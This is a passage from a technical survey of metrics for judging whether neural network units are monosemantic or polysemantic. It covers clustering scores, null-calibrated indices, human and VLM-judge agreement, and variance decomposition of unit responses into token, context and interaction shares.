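A high value means the top inputs fall into two groups with little in common. But a clustering algorithm set to find two clusters will always return two, even when the inputs form a single group. Researchers often check the result with the silhouette. For each input, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The input's silhouette is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the clustering's silhouette is the average over all inputs. This average is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and close to 0 when the division is arbitrary.

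The table shows these scores for invented units, each with 20 top images. Similarity is 0.9 between images of the same kind and 0.1 between images of different kinds, and distance is 1 minus similarity. Where the images have no natural division, the table uses an even split.

| Top 20 images | Clarity | Polysemanticity | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dogs | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 19 dogs and 1 car | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
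| 10 dogs and 10 cars | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 20 loosely related images (0.48 for every pair) | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 20 unrelated images | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0 |

Clarity is the same for the unit with two clear themes and the unit with one vague theme. Polysemanticity distinguishes them, but a single stray car image raises it as much as an even split between two themes does, so it needs a minimum cluster size. The silhouette is 0 both for 20 images of dogs and for 20 unrelated images, so labeling every unit with a low silhouette monosemantic would include units whose top inputs have nothing in common. Reporting Clarity alongside a clustering score avoids this mistake.

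All of these scores also depend on how the embedding model measures similarity. Suppose a unit responds to diagonal stripes, and its top images show a zebra, a shirt and a fence. An embedding model that groups images by subject will give the unit a low Clarity, even though the unit responds to a single feature. Cropping each image to the active patch reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The same approach works for text. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks the texts that activate a neuron into short segments, embeds them and clusters them. For one neuron in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, the segments formed several well-separated clusters, each with its own semantic or structural pattern. Text adds a complication, since segments may resemble each other only because they share a word.

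### The Polysemanticity Index

Raw similarity scores have no natural threshold, because a Clarity of 0.5 may be high for one dataset and low for another. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, try to solve this by comparing each score with a null distribution, the values the score takes when the data have no structure. They applied their index to channels in the last two stages of ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier.

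For each channel, they find the 50 image patches with the highest activations and embed them with CLIP. They then compute three scores.

The first, $S$, is the silhouette. They cluster the patches into two, three, four and five groups and keep the highest silhouette.

The second, $Q$, measures whether the clusters match the dataset's class labels, so the method isn't entirely free of labels. It is the normalised mutual information

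$$Q = \frac{2\,I(\text{class};\text{cluster})}{H(\text{class}) + H(\text{cluster})},$$

which is 1 if each cluster contains exactly one class and each class falls in one cluster. It can be well above 0 by accident. If the 50 patches come from 50 different classes, any split into two halves gives a $Q$ of 0.30, even a random one.

The third score, $D$, measures how clearly each cluster can be named. CLIP can embed text in the same space as images, so Gupta and Kumar compare each cluster's average embedding with 1,602 short descriptions. They subtract the second-best similarity from the best and average this gap over the clusters. The formula doesn't compare clusters with each other, although they present $D$ as a measure of how distinct the clusters are. Two clusters that both clearly match "dog" would score as well as one that matches "dog" and one that matches "car". The descriptions consist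 of 267 names in six phrasings each. Unless the calculation merges the phrasings, the two best matches may be two phrasings of the same name, and the gap would then reflect only the wording.

To calibrate each score, Gupta and Kumar generate 20 randomised versions of the data and compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the score across them. The calibrated version of $S$, for example, is

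$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{S-\mu_S}{\sigma_S + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A score at chance level becomes 0.5. The index is the product $\hat{S}\hat{Q}\hat{D}$, so a channel needs good results on all three to score highly, and one at chance on all three gets 0.125. The calibrated scores flatten out quickly: a $z$ of 3 gives 0.95 and a $z$ of 6 gives 0.998. The index therefore reflects how confidently one can reject chance more than how polysemantic a channel is.

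### Testing the calibration

The calibration of $S$ has a basic flaw. To create data without clusters, Gupta and Kumar multiply all of a channel's embeddings by the same random rotation matrix $R$. But a rotation preserves every angle and distance:

$$(R\mathbf{z}_i)\cdot(R\mathbf{z}_j) = \mathbf{z}_i^\top R^\top R\,\mathbf{z}_j = \mathbf{z}_i \cdot \mathbf{z}_j,$$

because $R^\top R$ is the identity matrix. If we draw two clumps of dots on a sheet of paper and turn the sheet, the clumps are still there. The silhouette depends only on distances, so any given clustering has the same silhouette before and after the rotation. The one thing that can differ is the clustering itself, because the algorithm, k-means, usually starts from random positions and can settle on a different result each time. This null can test nothing beyond that noise.

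With this null, $\hat{S}$ should stay around 0.5 for every channel, so it shouldn't distinguish real channels from randomised ones. But Gupta and Kumar report that $\hat{S}$ alone separates them with an AUC of 1.000 in the last stage of the network and 0.960 in the stage before. They attribute this to the rotations destroying the geometric structure, which rotations can't do. Their code may differ from the description, for example by rotating each embedding with its own matrix, which would break up the clusters. For the full index in the last stage, their table gives an AUC of 0.987, but the text beside it gives 0.599.

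One of the two nulls they suggest for $D$ has a similar problem. Shuffling which description goes with which text embedding changes the name of the best match but not the set of similarities, so the gap stays the same. The other null, which uses descriptions from an unrelated domain, does change the gap.

The null for $Q$ shuffles the cluster assignments among the patches, which is a sound and standard permutation test. $\hat{Q}$ alone separates real from randomised channels with an AUC of 0.934 in the last stage. This is good evidence that the clusters correspond to image classes, but weaker evidence about the channels, because CLIP tends to place images of the same class close together whatever a channel responds to. Fifty patches drawn at random from a handful of classes would probably also form clusters that match the labels. A more informative null would cluster patches chosen without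 reference to the channel.

Gupta and Kumar also ran an experiment that doesn't rely on the calibration. For ten high-scoring channels, they took images that activated the channel and replaced the most active patch with a different one. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the channel's typical range. Patches from the channel's other cluster or from an unrelated channel lowered it. These channels, like CLIP, therefore distinguish between the clusters.

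However, this result is odd for a polysemantic channel, because patches from the other cluster are also among the 50 that activated it most and should activate it strongly. Each kind of patch may activate the channel only in suitable surroundings, which would make the response context-dependent. Alternatively, pasting a patch into a very different picture may create artificial edges that disturb the response. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only ten channels picked for their high scores.

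The index is also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar recomputed $D$ for 200 channels with a different CLIP text encoder, the new scores had a rank correlation of about 0.21 with the originals. Using 40 top patches instead of 50 gave a rank correlation of 0.42 with the originals. The "most polysemantic" channels under one version of the index would therefore mostly differ from those under another.

This instability matters less for averages over many channels, such as their finding that the last stage of the network is more polysemantic than the previous one. But the strongest channels in the previous stage responded to textures and simple patterns, while those in the last stage responded to objects such as dog faces and car wheels. Objects match class labels and short descriptions better than textures do, so $Q$ and $D$ could rise with depth even if channels in both stages had the same number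 of themes.

### Agreement with people

An interpretability score should agree with human judgement. In the usual test, people see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images would activate it more. A unit's human score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50% on average.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, proposed an early automatic substitute. Their Interpretability Index is the average pairwise similarity of a unit's top five images, much like Clarity. To check it, they used a similarity model to predict people's answers on the human test, selecting the new image most similar to any one of the unit's top images. The predictions matched people's answers for the early layers of a ResNet-50, with an AUC of up to 0.71,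 but less well for later layers, so they restricted the rest of their analysis of the network to an early layer. Their similarity measure, LPIPS, compares local visual structure, which may explain why it worked better for units that respond to textures than for those that respond to objects.

In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, improved on this with DreamSim, a similarity model trained to match human judgements. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the example images with high and low activations, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the new images, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity between an image and a set. The estimated probability of a correct answer is

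$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha$ sets how confident the answers are. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tests. The paper gives $\alpha$ as 0.16, but cosine similarities would then limit the score to 0.65, and many reported scores are close to 1. Dividing by 0.16 instead of multiplying gives values in the right range.

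Across 767 units from nine models, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human results. Random variation in the human answers would limit even a perfect score's correlation to about 0.82. To test the score's predictions, Zimmermann and colleagues selected the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in each of two networks and recruited 236 new participants. People did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, and the correlation was 0.85. Because the score doesn't require human participants, they could apply it to more than 70 million units in 835 models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units.

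But the score measures how predictable a unit is, not whether it is monosemantic. The invented unit has ten dogs and ten cars among its top images, and we can suppose that its weakest images are all unrelated. A new dog then has an average similarity of 0.5 to the top images and 0.1 to the weak ones, which gives a $p$ of 0.92 if we divide by 0.16. A unit with 20 dogs as its top images would get 0.99. People would also find the dog-and-car unit easy to predict, since they could look for dogs and cars.

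*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) directly compares measures of polysemanticity with human judgement. It evaluates concept bottleneck models, which detect a set of concepts in an image and then classify the image using only those concepts. Some of these models learn their concepts without labels, so researchers have to find out afterwards whether each concept has a single meaning.

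An existing score, Concept Polysemantic Entropy, uses text descriptions of a concept's top 15 images. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, describes the relevant part of each image in short phrases. The score is the entropy of these phrases divided by its maximum possible value. All the models scored as highly polysemantic. Two models that learn concepts with a type of sparse autoencoder had some of the worst scores, although earlier user studies had found their concepts largely monosemantic.

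The formula may be one reason. If the vision-language model describes three similar pictures as "puppy", "brown dog" and "furry face", and the method doesn't merge these phrases, the entropy rises even though the pictures share one theme. Dividing by the maximum also removes most of the information about the number of themes, because phrases that occur equally often give a score of 1 whether there are five of them or fifteen.

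Alshami and colleagues proposed the Visual Polysemanticity Score, which clusters DINOv2 embeddings of the image regions without using language. A concept counts as polysemantic if its best silhouette score exceeds a threshold. By this measure, the two sparse-autoencoder models had the lowest share of polysemantic concepts, in line with the user studies. The share depends heavily on the threshold, and at high thresholds nearly all concepts in every model count as monosemantic.

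In the same paper, 45 people judged 60 concepts. The visual score had a rank correlation of 0.51 with their judgements, and the entropy score had 0.18. The entropy score therefore agreed weakly with people on individual concepts, even though its ranking of models contradicted earlier studies. The paper reports both correlations as statistically significant, but its p-values don't fit 60 concepts. With 60 concepts, a correlation of 0.18 would have a p-value of about 0.18, which is not significant. The visual score looks better, but with a correlation of 0.51 it could still be quite wrong about any single concept.

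### A vision-language model as judge

Many researchers now ask a vision-language model whether a unit's top images have something in common, instead of using a similarity formula. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used this approach to test whether neurons become more monosemantic as models grow. They focused on "Rosetta neurons", which have a close counterpart in another, independently trained model. Two neurons form a Rosetta pair if each is the other's best match, measured by the correlation between their activations on the same inputs.

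The number of Rosetta neurons grew more slowly than the total number of neurons, roughly as that total raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by about 60%.

To measure selectivity in vision models, Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most, with maps of where it was active, and asked whether a single visual feature explained all of them. In larger models, GPT-5.4 judged a higher share of Rosetta neurons and a lower share of other neurons to be monosemantic. They call this the Neuron Polarization Effect. They also measured excess kurtosis, which requires no judge and reflects how much rare extreme values dominate a distribution. The kurtosis of the neurons' inputs, measured before the nonlinearity, rose with model size for Rosetta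 neurons and stayed flat or fell for the rest, in both vision and language models.

The judge, GPT-5.4, was checked with a prediction task. After seeing a neuron's top 20 images, it had to pick out which of ten new images would activate the neuron. Five were the next images in the ranking, and the other five came from the bottom half. GPT-5.4 classified 79% of the images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It identified 70% of the activating images, and 87% of the images it picked were correct.

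This shows that GPT-5.4 can extract real information about a neuron from its top images. It doesn't directly test the "monosemantic" or "polysemantic" verdict, because a judge that recognised two unrelated themes could use both to make correct predictions. The task is also fairly easy, since it leaves out the images between the 25th and the middle of the ranking.

The share of neurons that GPT-5.4 classified as monosemantic fell as Dravid and colleagues increased the number of top images from 2 to 50. This is expected, because almost any two images have something in common, and each extra image is another chance to find an exception. The rates began to level off at around 20 images. The gap between Rosetta neurons and others stayed about the same throughout, so the comparison between the two groups is more reliable than either group's percentage.

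The percentages also depend on the judge's instructions. Dravid and colleagues told the judge to accept any shared feature, including an abstract concept or a texture that is hard to name. They acknowledge that a neuron that responds to cats and dogs could count as monosemantic if the category is mammals and polysemantic if it is species, so they treat their results as evidence about trends in groups of neurons.

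The choice of units can also inflate the results. In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that explanations of their neurons applied to 83% of the neurons' top images. But they kept only the 20 neurons in each layer whose top 20 images were most similar to each other, and they tested each explanation on the same images they had used to write it. An estimate for the whole layer would need randomly chosen neurons and new images.

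### What the top inputs leave out

In a dataset of 50,000 images, the top 20 make up 0.04%. Suppose a unit has a response of 10 to each of 100 lighthouses, 3 to each of 5,000 dogs and 0 to everything else. Its top 20 images, and even its top 100, all show lighthouses, so clarity is high, a judge calls the unit monosemantic, and a person can easily predict which images activate it most. Yet 98% of the images that activate the unit show dogs, and dogs account for 94% of its total activation. If later layers use the weaker responses, the label "lighthouse unit" is wrong for most of what the unit does. The reverse happened with the bus channel in GoogLeNet, which had a high average response to buses but no bus among its top 100 images.

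Using more top images helps only if there are enough to reach the other responses. In this example, even 100 images would reveal nothing new. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that, for this reason, their index can miss polysemanticity at moderate activations.

Dravid and colleagues compared two neurons from the language model Pythia-6.9B. Both had top inputs that a language model labelled as JavaScript, but only one was a Rosetta neuron. The researchers used each neuron to search for JavaScript in a collection of code in six programming languages. They selected the functions with the highest average activation until the amount of selected text matched the amount of JavaScript in the collection, about 6% of the total. They scored the selections by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect result. The Rosetta neuron scored 0.98. The other scored 0.09, barely better than the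 0.06 of a random selection, because it also responded to PHP and to web code in general. The switch to new data and average activations may explain part of the difference, but it applied to both neurons.

Most tests of top-input methods also use extreme examples, so they have the same limitation. The Machine Interpretability Score, for example, takes its new images from the two ends of the unit's activation range. When Klindt and colleagues chose images with less extreme activations, their automatic test became less accurate for individual neurons and for other directions in activation space.

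A better check uses a unit's whole range of activations. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) compared 11 ways of splitting a DINOv2 model's representation into more interpretable units, along with the model's original neurons. They scored the similarity of each unit's top inputs and had vision-language models rank the methods, also based on top inputs. They then added a metric called SIM@1, which measures how well a single concept assigned to each unit predicts its activation across the entire dataset.

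The results depended on the metric. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation came first with the vision-language judges, fifth on similarity and seventh on SIM@1. Principal component analysis scored below the original neurons on similarity (33.0 against 36.2) but above them on SIM@1 (14.5 against 10.5). SIM@1 is also limited to concepts from a fixed list. Without a suitable list, a researcher can still divide the unit's range of responses into bands, draw random inputs from each and compute Clarity for each band. For the lighthouse unit, the inputs with responses around 3 would all show dogs.

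## Splitting a response into token, context and their combination

The scores described so far don't separate the effect of a token from the effect of its context. To separate them, a researcher has to compare the same token across contexts and different tokens within one context. Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, uses these comparisons to divide the variance of a unit's response into parts due to the token, the context and their combination.

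### The token share

Suppose a researcher records a unit's response $r$ at many positions in a collection of text. Let $\mu$ be the mean of all the responses and $m_t$ the mean at positions where the current token is $t$. Each response's distance from the overall mean has two parts:

$$r - \mu = (m_t - \mu) + (r - m_t).$$

The variance is the average of the square of this distance. When we square the right-hand side and average it over all positions, the cross term disappears, because the distances $r - m_t$ average to zero for each token. The result is the law of total variance:

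$$\text{Var}(r) = \sum_t p_t (m_t - \mu)^2 + \sum_t p_t \sigma_t^2.$$

Here $p_t$ is the fraction of positions with token $t$, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the response at those positions. The first sum is the variance between tokens and the second is the variance within tokens. The token share is the first sum divided by the total:

$$\text{token share} = \frac{\sum_t p_t (m_t - \mu)^2}{\text{Var}(r)}.$$

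The token share is the fraction of the variance in a unit's response that a lookup table with one value per token could predict. Suppose a unit's response to "bank" is 6 in a financial article and 4 in a novel, and its response to "the" is 2 in the article and 0 in the novel. The token means are 5 and 1, and the overall mean is 3. The variance is 4 between tokens and 1 within them, so the token share is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

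### What the rest of the variance contains

One minus the token share covers all variation in the response that can occur while the token stays the same. This includes the effect of context, the interaction between token and context, and the effect of position, so the remainder is not in general a score for context-dependence alone. It works as one in the example because the remaining 0.2 comes entirely from the financial article raising the response to both tokens by 2.

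Suppose a unit responds only in the first half of the model's context window. If every token is equally common in both halves, the token share is 0 and the remainder is 1, even though no other word affects the unit. Researchers can remove this effect by comparing responses at the same position or by treating position as a separate factor.

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured the effect of position in whole layers of several language models by averaging the activations at each position over many texts. The ratio of the position effect's magnitude to that of the activations as a whole was roughly 0.8 in GPT-2 and BERT, about 0.3 in BLOOM, and between 0.07 and 0.21 in Llama 2. (These ratios are not shares of variance.) GPT-2 and BERT add a learned vector for each position to the input, while BLOOM and Llama 2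 represent position only inside attention, which may explain the difference.

Song and Zhong also estimated a context effect by averaging each text's activations over all its positions. Their method has no term for the current token, so most of the token's effect ends up in their remainder. The terms "remainder" and "context effect" can therefore refer to different quantities in different papers.

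*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) makes a similar split for image models, where small image patches take the place of tokens. It divides a patch's activation into an overall mean, a position effect and a remainder called content, which combines the patch's own appearance with the influence of its surroundings. These two are harder to separate than token and context in text, because two photographs rarely contain exactly the same patch. A researcher would first have to sort the patches into types.

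### Two tokens in two contexts

The smallest useful example has two tokens, "bank" and "the", and two contexts, financial articles and novels. Suppose all four combinations are equally common. The response to token $t$ in context $c$ is then

$$r_{tc} = \mu + \alpha_t + \beta_c + \gamma_{tc}.$$

The token effect $\alpha_t$ is the token's mean minus the overall mean, and the context effect $\beta_c$ is the context's mean minus the overall mean. The interaction is whatever these two effects leave unexplained:

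$$\gamma_{tc} = r_{tc} - m_t - m_c + \mu.$$

Because the combinations are equally common, the variances of the three effects add up to the total variance. Dividing each variance by the total gives three shares that sum to 1. The table shows these shares for four invented units.

| Unit | "bank", financial | "bank", novel | "the", financial | "the", novel | Token share | Context share | Interaction share |
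|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Context | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conjunction | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Exclusive-or | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The conjunction unit's response is 4 to "bank" in financial articles and 0 in the other three cells, so its overall mean is 1. Its mean is 2 for "bank" and 0 for "the", so the token effect is +1 or −1, with a variance of 1. The context effect has the same size. For "bank" in a financial article, the overall mean plus the two effects is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, but the response is 4, so the interaction is 1. The interaction is also 1 or −1 in the other three cells. The total variance is 3, and the token, context and interaction effects each account for a third of it.

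The exclusive-or unit responds to "bank" in financial articles and to "the" in novels. Its mean response is 2 for each token and for each context, so knowing only the token or only the context doesn't help predict the response, but knowing both determines it. A token share of 0 doesn't show that a unit ignores the token. This unit and the context unit both have a token share of 0, so one minus the token share is 1 for both, but only the context unit responds equally to the two tokens within each context.

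Neuroscientists would call the conjunction and exclusive-or units examples of nonlinear mixed selectivity. The earlier unit with responses of 6, 4, 2 and 0 has linear mixed selectivity because it depends on both token and context, but its interaction is zero.

A strong interaction can account for a small share of the variance. In the earlier example, a neuron adds 2 spikes for a picture, 3 for a task and 9 for both. Over the four equally common conditions, including the one with neither, the interaction accounts for only 9% of the variance. The picture and the task have large average effects of their own, partly because the combined response raises both averages.

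The shares also depend on how common the tokens and contexts are. If "bank" makes up a fraction $p$ of the tokens in every context, and financial articles make up a fraction $q$ of the text, the shares for the conjunction unit are

$$\frac{q(1-p)}{1-pq}, \qquad \frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}, \qquad \frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

for token, context and interaction. When $p$ and $q$ are both 1/2, each share is 1/3. When "bank" is 1% of the tokens and financial articles are 10% of the text, they become 0.10, 0.01 and 0.89. The unit hasn't changed, but its context share has nearly vanished. The context share is an average over all tokens, and the context has no effect on 99% of them. Shares from two collections of text are therefore comparable only if the tokens and contexts have similar frequencies.

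### How the nonlinearity creates an interaction

A unit's own nonlinearity can create an interaction between token and context. Suppose the weighted sum inside a ReLU unit starts at −4, and "bank" and a financial context each add 4. The sum is 4 with both, 0 with either alone and −4 with neither. These sums contain no interaction, since the token and the context each contribute a fixed amount. The ReLU turns −4 into 0, which produces the conjunction unit. The interaction share is therefore 0 before the nonlinearity and 1/3 after it.

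The exclusive-or unit can't arise in this way. If the token and context contributions were simply added, the unit's two active combinations would have the same total input as its two silent ones. The active pair's total is 8, but the silent pair's can't exceed 0 because each silent input must be 0 or less. An exclusive-or response from a single ReLU unit is therefore evidence that earlier layers had already combined token and context.

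*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* examines the inputs of neurons only at the token "the". The conjunction unit never responds to "the", so its responses to that token would show no context-dependence. But its input there still changes from −4 in a novel to 0 in a financial article, which the method could detect. The response of a neuron found this way may therefore depend on context only at certain other tokens.

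Gated neurons can have negative responses, which can cancel out positive ones in a token's mean. Suppose a neuron gives 4 for "bank" in financial articles, −4 for "bank" in novels and 0 for "the" in both. Its mean response to each token is 0, so its token share is 0, even though it responds only to "bank". Half of its variance belongs to the context and half to the interaction. For such neurons, it helps to also calculate the shares separately for positive and negative responses.

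### Rare tokens and chance

In real text, the token share tends to be too high, especially when many tokens are rare. Even if a unit's response doesn't depend on the current token, its mean responses to different tokens will differ by chance in a finite sample. If a token occurs only once, its mean equals its single response, so the lookup table reproduces that response exactly.

We can calculate the size of this bias by imagining that someone shuffles the $N$ responses at random among the positions, which breaks any link with the tokens. Let $S^2$ be the sample variance of all the responses. For a token that occurs $n_t$ times, the expected squared distance between its mean and the overall mean is

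$$\frac{S^2}{n_t}\left(1 - \frac{n_t}{N}\right).$$

Multiplying by $n_t$ and adding up over all $k$ token types gives $(k-1)S^2$. The corresponding total for all the variation is $(N-1)S^2$. The expected token share is therefore

$$b = \frac{k-1}{N-1}.$$

With 5,000 types in 50,000 positions, this is about 0.10. If every token occurred only once, the token share would be 1 for every unit. The result holds for any distribution of responses, including one with many zeros.

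A simple correction subtracts the bias and rescales the result so that a perfect score stays at 1:

$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{\text{token share} - b}{1 - b}.$$

With $b$ at 0.10, a measured share of 0.55 becomes 0.50 and a measured share of 0.10 becomes 0. Statisticians call this formula epsilon squared, and it is equivalent to adjusted $R^2$ in regression. Some corrected shares will be slightly negative. Replacing them with zero would make the average over many units too high.

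The correction treats every position as an independent observation, but positions in the same text are not independent. Suppose a unit responds throughout articles about cricket, and one bowler's name occurs 20 times, all in the same article. The name will have a high mean response because of the article, but the formula will count it as 20 independent pieces of evidence, so the corrected share will still be too high.

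A more robust method splits the documents into two halves and calculates the token means in each. Instead of squaring a token's distance from the overall mean, it multiplies the distance in one half by the distance in the other. Suppose a token's true distance is 2, and chance adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability in each half. Squaring gives 9 or 1, which averages to 5 and overstates the true squared distance of 4. Multiplying the two independent halves gives 9, 3, 3 or 1, which averages to 4. Names that occur in only one document drop out, because they have no mean in the other half. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for the activations of whole layers, but splits individual observations instead of documents, and repeats the split 200 times to see how much the result varies.

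Keeping only tokens that occur at least $m$ times also limits the bias to about $1/m$. A minimum of 50 occurrences limits it to about 0.02, but the result describes only common tokens.

Estimating the interaction share takes more data than estimating the token share. With 100 tokens and 50 types of context, there are 5,000 combinations. If 50,000 positions are divided evenly among them, chance alone gives a token share of 0.002 and an interaction share of 0.097. A network always gives the same response to the same text, so this chance variation comes from differences between texts with the same context label, such as two financial articles, which may affect a unit very differently.

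Treating each text as its own context would remove those differences, but most combinations of token and text never occur. Researchers cannot calculate the interaction without the missing combinations, and can obtain them only by altering the texts.

### Token and position neurons in translation models

Researchers used these shares on single neurons before the current generation of language models. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) studied recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. They ranked the 500 neurons in the last layer of an encoder, the part of the network that reads the source sentence, by how closely they matched neurons in other trained models. For the top ten neurons in each ranking, they calculated the percentages of variance explained by the token and by position in the sentence.

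In a model that translated English into Spanish, some neurons depended almost entirely on either the token or its position. Neuron 228 had a token share of 96% and a position share of 0.38%, while neuron 464 had a token share of 10% and a position share of 92%. Neurons 90, 221 and 394 had token shares between 22% and 30% and position shares of 1% or less, so most of their variance came from the other words in the sentence and from interactions.

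The type of neuron ranked highest depended on the method. One method ranked highest the neurons with a close match in every other model, and eight of its top ten had position shares of at least 63%. Another ranked neurons by how well all the neurons of another model together predicted them, and seven of its top ten had token shares of at least 83%. Bau and colleagues suggest that a few neurons can represent position because it is simple, while information about tokens is often spread over many neurons. The top ten neurons on either list are therefore a poor guide to what is typical of the layer.

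Neuron 124 had a position share of 77% and a token share of 48%, which add up to 125%. The sum can exceed 100% when the factors overlap. A full stop usually comes at the end of a sentence and "The" often comes at the beginning, so the token carries information about the position. Rare words increase the overlap, since a word that occurs once in the sample has only one position.

Tokens and contexts overlap in the same way. Suppose that 90% of the occurrences of "bank" are in financial articles and 10% are in novels, that these proportions are reversed for "river", and that both words are equally common. A unit that outputs 4 for every word of a financial article and 0 for every word of a novel has a mean output of 3.6 for "bank" and 0.4 for "river". Its token share is 0.64, although its output depends only on the context.

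One solution is to choose examples so that every token is equally common in every context. Another is to add the factors one at a time and count only what each new factor explains beyond the earlier ones. These shares never total more than 100%, but the order matters because the first factor receives all the overlap. For neuron 124, position explains 77% if it comes first, leaving at most 23% for the token. If the token comes first, it explains 48%, leaving at most 52% for position.

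### Token, position and context neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied the law of total variance to yes-or-no labels, such as whether the current token contains a digit. For a label that is true at a fraction $\beta$ of positions, their score is

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2_{\text{no}} + \beta\,\sigma^2_{\text{yes}}}{\sigma^2},$$

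where $\sigma^2_{\text{yes}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{no}}$ are the variances of the activation where the label is true and false, and $\sigma^2$ is the total variance. This is the token share with two groups instead of thousands, so the bias from rare tokens almost disappears. When a label depends only on the current token, its score can't be higher than the token share. It can be much lower. If a neuron responds equally to two rare words that are equally common, a label for one of them explains only about half of the variance, while the token share is 1.

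They developed several hundred such tests to classify "universal" neurons, which respond to nearly the same inputs as neurons in other copies of the model trained from different random starting points. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium met their threshold for universality, so the results are weak evidence of how common each type of neuron is in the whole network.

The most common type was the unigram neuron, which responds to one word or part of a word. Most unigram neurons were in the first two layers. The same word can correspond to several tokens, depending on its capitalisation and whether a space precedes it. Some unigram neurons responded to only some of these versions, and grouping the versions as one word would lower such a neuron's token share.

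Other neurons responded to the previous token, including one that was active almost exactly when that token contained a comma. Gurnee and colleagues found more of these neurons, mostly in layers 4 to 6, by running the same tests with every label moved one position along. Position neurons were most common in the earliest layers. Context neurons responded to a type of text, such as medical abstracts or text in languages other than English.

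The previous-token, position and context neurons could all have low token shares. A comma immediately before a word and the topic of a whole document both count as context, so the share cannot show which one matters. The tests distinguish them, but only where someone has thought of a suitable label. For topic labels, Gurnee and colleagues relied partly on the source of each text, and they expected to miss many interpretable neurons.

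One study that compared neurons across models left out line breaks, padding and the special marker that opens each text. Leaving these out is also sensible when computing token shares, because some neurons respond very strongly to the opening marker. Suppose a neuron's response is 100 at the marker, which occurs once in every 512 positions. Elsewhere, its response has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the token has no effect. The token share is 0.95 with the marker included and 0 without it.

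### Concentration on a few tokens

A related score measures how much of a unit's activation comes from a small number of tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranks tokens by a feature's mean activation on them and calculates the fraction of the feature's total activation that comes from the top 30. This fraction exceeded one half for 30% to 78% of the top-ranked features examined, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

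This is a good reason to suspect that many of these features respond to particular words. But a high concentration doesn't rule out context-dependence. The conjunction unit responds only to "bank", so its concentration is 100%, but its token share is only 10% when "bank" is 1% of the tokens and financial articles are 10% of the text. It is useful to report both measures, because concentration shows which tokens a unit responds to and the token share shows whether knowing the token is enough to predict the response.

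### Variance and information in whole layers

Several studies from 2026 split the activations of whole layers instead of single units. If unit $j$ has variance $V_j$ and token share $s_j$, the token share of the layer is

$$\frac{\sum_j V_j s_j}{\sum_j V_j}.$$

A layer's token share is the average of its units' token shares, weighted by their variance. Suppose one unit has a variance of 1,000 and a token share of 0.1, while 999 others each have a variance of 1 and a token share of 0.9. The layer's token share is then about 0.5, although no unit has a share near that value.

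*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) applied the law of total variance to the hidden states of 14 language models. A hidden state is the vector that the model passes from one layer to the next at a given position. Between 79% and 91% of the variance lay within token classes in 13 of the models, and 69% did in GPT-2 XL. Every class had at least 50 examples, so chance can account for only a small part of the variance between classes.

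Abrahao grouped the positions by the next token in the text, not by the token the model was reading, so this result does not imply a token share of 9% to 21%. The two groupings can give opposite results. Suppose a unit responds only to the current token "the", and the next token is "dog" or "cat". If "the" precedes half of the occurrences of each, the unit has a token share of 1, but its mean response is the same for both next tokens. The figure of 79–91% therefore measures how much hidden states vary when the next token is the same. It does not measure context-dependence, and it is not a property of any single neuron.

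Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, used the current token and the tokens before it, and measured information instead of variance. Information obeys a chain rule similar to adding factors one at a time:

$$I(Z; x_t, x_{t-1}) = I(Z; x_t) + I(Z; x_{t-1} \mid x_t).$$

Here $Z$ is the model's activation vector, $x_t$ is the current token and $x_{t-1}$ is the one before it. The last term is the information the previous token adds once the current token is known. Repeating this step for the two tokens before that gives the information for each context width, up to four tokens in total.

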